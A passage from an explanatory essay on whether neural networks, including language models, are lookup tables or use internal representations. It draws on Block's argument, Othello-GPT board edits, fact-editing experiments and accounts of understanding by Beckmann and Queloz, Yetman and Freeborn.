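The changes have to fit together, because one table entry can also affect many conversations. Block describes a version of his machine that stores replies as a branching tree, in which all conversations that begin the same way share a branch. He suggests that the programmers write what his Aunt Bertha would say. Suppose one of her early replies mentions that she has a dog, and somebody changes that reply to mention a cat. The new reply appears in every conversation that passes through that point, but if the person later asks what she feeds it, the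 machine still prints an answer about dog food. The programmers would have to rewrite every later reply that depends on the pet. A system that stored the kind of pet once and consulted it each time would need only one change.

Editing Othello-GPT's internal board and replacing Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku were versions of this test, and both networks passed. The Othello result is especially strong evidence because the edits also worked for boards that no sequence of moves can reach, and a table of move sequences can't contain entries for those boards.

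Editing the board can't by itself rule out a pair of lookup tables, one that turns the moves into a board and another that turns the board into a list of legal moves. With these tables, an edit would still change the answers coherently, although each stage was only a lookup. But a complete table of boards would need up to 3 × 10³⁰ entries, so the network has to break the board into smaller parts and combine what it finds in them. That leaves little of the original claim that it retrieves a stored answer for each input.

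Beckmann and Queloz consider a subtler objection, that the board may be in Othello-GPT only in the way the jet stream is in a climate model. The model may have no variable for the jet stream, although an expert could find it in the model's calculations. They reply that simple linear probes can read the board, and that the probe directions for neighbouring squares lie close together and form a rough grid. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a network could have such structure without using it. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether the network uses the grid, and that earlier work found a weaker grid even with probes trained on random transformations of the moves. The edits are a much better reply, because they show that changing the network's internal board changes what the network does.

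The test can wrongly indicate that a network uses a state, because the edited pattern of activity may also carry a second piece of information that affects the answers. Yetman describes a check for this, which is to confirm that a probe for the second piece of information gives the same reading after the edit. The test can also miss a state that the network does use, if another part of the network is enough to produce the same answer when that state is edited. The backup attention heads described earlier create this problem.

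The edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome was tested with rephrased questions, which are an easier version of the test because they all ask for the same fact. A harder version would ask which river runs near the tower, or what language its ticket sellers speak. If only the stated location changed, the edit would have replaced an entry in a table of facts, and the model would have some mechanism for matching different wordings to that entry. If the other answers changed too, the model would be using the location as a shared variable.

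### Are heuristics compressed tables?

Othello-GPT's narrow rules and the range and remainder rules in language models are somewhere between a lookup table and a general method. Block's paper discusses a related case. He notes that his machine converses perfectly, whereas real people misread sentences, get bored and lose track. He suggests that matching most people might require only a relatively small collection of conversation trees "plus a bag of tricks".

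The tricks he has in mind come from ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966 that imitated a psychiatrist. It looked for key words and ranked them, with "father" above "everybody". If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it would ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Block considers the program totally unintelligent, though it fooled people in short conversations. He thinks such tricks would reduce the memory the lookup-table machine needs without making it any smarter.

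On this view, a bag of heuristics is a compressed table. The two-rule adder from the start of this reference fits this description well, because both rules are still lists, but together they take only about 2,700 bits, compared with 76,000 for the full table.

The opposing view starts from how the rules interact. ELIZA mostly picks one rule and prints its reply. When it finds nothing better, it can bring back an earlier sentence containing "my", but it does nothing with the sentence's content. Othello-GPT's rules write to and read from a shared record of the board, so an answer can depend on a combination of squares that no single rule covers. Apart from the record of the conversation so far, Block's machine never produces an intermediate result that another step could use.

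The opposing view seems right about Block's machine. Rules that share variables and combine their results do a kind of processing that the machine lacks, and some sets of local rules even amount to a general algorithm carried out in parallel. But Block never defined how rich a system's processing must be for it to count as intelligent, so a system that uses such rules could process information more richly than his machine and still not be intelligent.

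Heuristics raise a related difficulty for Yetman. BERT, a language model from 2018, often judged that one sentence followed from another if it used only words from that other sentence. By that rule, "the dog chased the cat" implies "the cat chased the dog". The rule works on many ordinary test sets but fails badly on tests designed to expose it. Yetman's third condition requires behaviour to survive changes in circumstances, and he concludes that the amount of change required depends on what one wants to explain. The rule may help to explain BERT's good scores on an ordinary test set, but not a general ability to understand sentences, which BERT's failures on the other tests suggest it didn't have.

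People also rely on stored answers and rules of thumb. Pupils memorize single-digit sums, and an adult may estimate a restaurant bill by rounding. If relying on these ruled out intelligence, people would not count as intelligent either. Block's machine is unusual because it does nothing except retrieve. Finding a table or a heuristic in a network is therefore poor evidence that the network resembles it, unless one can also show that the network contains little else.

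### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think the question of whether language models understand is too coarse. They take understanding to be the grasping of connections, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding by the things they connect.

Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. The main example is Claude 3 Sonnet's internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects such concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball. It also includes tracking changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them, such as the rotation method for modular addition.

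The evidence is weaker for the highest level, principled understanding. Their best example is a one-layer network that only does modular addition. They regard induction heads as only a step towards this kind of understanding, because copying doesn't connect any facts. They mention several other circuits in language models, including one that tracks line length to decide where to break a line. These circuits show that language models contain reusable procedures, but it is less clear that the procedures unify facts as the rotation method does.

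Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish rules a model learned in training from rules it discovers while working on a new problem, and they cite the ARC puzzles as evidence that models struggle with the second kind. That claim is already out of date, since the 2026 scores described earlier, on both the original puzzles and the newer games, show that current models can often work out unfamiliar rules.

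In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) places understanding on a single scale instead. A system understands some property of its subject to the extent that it has an internal model that captures real regularities, has a stable connection to the subject and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts clearly better than chance. A system that only memorizes its data scores zero. The two-rule adder would score above zero, and the more compact school method would score higher still. Calling heuristics a compressed table is therefore a much weaker criticism than it sounds, because compression is part of what Freeborn means by understanding.

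Freeborn also explains why one might call any network a curve fitter. Many networks use neurons that output zero for negative inputs and otherwise pass the input on unchanged. A network built from ordinary layers of such neurons divides all possible inputs into regions and applies a formula of the form

f(x) = Aₖx + bₖ

within region k. This looks a little like a table with one formula for each region. But the network doesn't store the formulas separately. They all come from the same weights, so changing one weight can change the formulas in many regions at once. The description as a curve fitter is correct and leaves open whether the curve captures a real regularity.

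Freeborn thinks current networks often understand, but in a fractured way. Their internal variables often don't match the natural variables of the subject, and their competence tends to be spread over fragments that work locally, with few principles that cover everything. He sets language models aside. For them, he thinks one must first ask whether they understand language, and then whether this lets them understand the world that language describes.

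None of these accounts establishes that a network has a mind. Yetman leaves open whether the representations he finds amount to beliefs or knowledge. Beckmann and Queloz cite Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) to support a point that all these positions can accept, that a model's training task reveals little about how the model performs it.

### Many mechanisms and the problem of trust

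According to Beckmann and Queloz, a language model usually works on a problem with a "motley mix" of mechanisms at once, some much better than others. Even a simple fact can involve more than one. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, one mechanism responds to words such as "plays" and "sport" and makes all sports more likely. Another responds to his name, makes basketball more likely and suppresses the alternatives. Beckmann and Queloz compare the result to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

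This makes them doubt how far we should trust such a model. A long record of right answers could come from a few principles that cover many cases or from many shallow rules, and the record doesn't show which. Even a good mechanism may not determine the answer. They describe research on logical arguments that found a circuit that handled an argument's form correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to the argument's content could override it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if it used the absurd premise that all vegetations are institutions.

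Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people make the same kind of mistake, but they think people can also notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases. That comparison may be a bit generous to people, who often don't do this. It also leaves out that a model can write out its reasoning and check it before answering, though shortcuts may still influence the answer.

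Users can also trust an answer because it has been checked. A proof that passes a check in Lean is valid whether the model found it through deep principles or thousands of bad guesses. Beckmann and Queloz's doubt is strongest when no such check exists, as when a model advises on an unusual medical case. Users then have to rely on the mechanism, and a good average on past cases is weak evidence that the advice is right.

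### What would count against each view

No discovery about networks could refute Block's argument, because it only requires his machine to be logically possible. An opponent would have to show that a system that only searches stored replies could be intelligent. Block says that if people turned out to work this way, he would have to call his machine intelligent on one theory of what the word "intelligent" refers to. But he is confident that they don't, and cites experiments in cognitive psychology.

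The claim that language models approximate Block's machine is much easier to refute. It is false for a given behaviour if changing one internal variable coherently changes many answers, including answers to inputs that were not in the training data. This has already been shown for Othello-GPT's moves, and replacing Texas with California inside a model gave good evidence against the claim for simple chains of facts. The claim still describes well how a model recites a memorized book.

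Yetman's case for a particular representation would fail if researchers ruled out backups and could still alter the supposed representation without affecting the behaviour. If every well-chosen probe failed to find the information, he would take this as a sign that the network probably relies on something like a lookup table. His general claim is only that models sometimes use representations, which makes it very hard to refute. One well-tested example is enough to support it, but does not show how often models use them.

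Beckmann and Queloz require a supposed concept to respond specifically to its object and influence the output, so an experiment can show that a model lacks it. Their doubt about trusting models would weaken if research showed that a model's more principled mechanisms reliably override shallower ones when the two conflict. The work on logical arguments suggests that they don't, but it covers only one kind of task.

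Freeborn's idea of fractured understanding would be wrong if networks typically relied on a few reusable principles stated in the natural variables of their subject. The modular-addition network comes close to this, but it is a single small case. Othello-GPT is harder to classify because its internal record uses the natural variables of the game, while the rules that fill in and read that record seem to be as fragmented as Freeborn would expect.
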